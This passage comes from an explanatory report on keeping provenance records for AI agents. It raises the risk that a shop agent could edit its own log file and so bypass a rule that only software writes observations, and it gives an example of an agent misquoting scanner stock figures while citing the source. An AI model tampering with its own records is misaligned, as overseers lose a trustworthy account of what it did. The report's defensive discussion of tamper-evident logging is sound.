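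The record also needs protection from the agent itself. If the shop agent can edit the log file directly, it can bypass a rule that only software writes observations. In their survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that would reveal tampering, and no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance.

Even a record with the right label can contain a misreading. Suppose the stock scanner returns 12 in storage and 60 on order, and the agent tells the customer that 60 are in storage, citing the scanner. The source and time are correct, but the statement is false, and the citation may make the mistake more convincing. In the tests on city records, every entry that the researchers could check against a data field came from a field in the cited result. DeepSeek V4 Flash still made computation errors in 262 of the 400 tasks, only 15 fewer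 than without the ledger. Keeping the scanner's exact output beside the agent's sentence at least lets another reader find the error without repeating the count.
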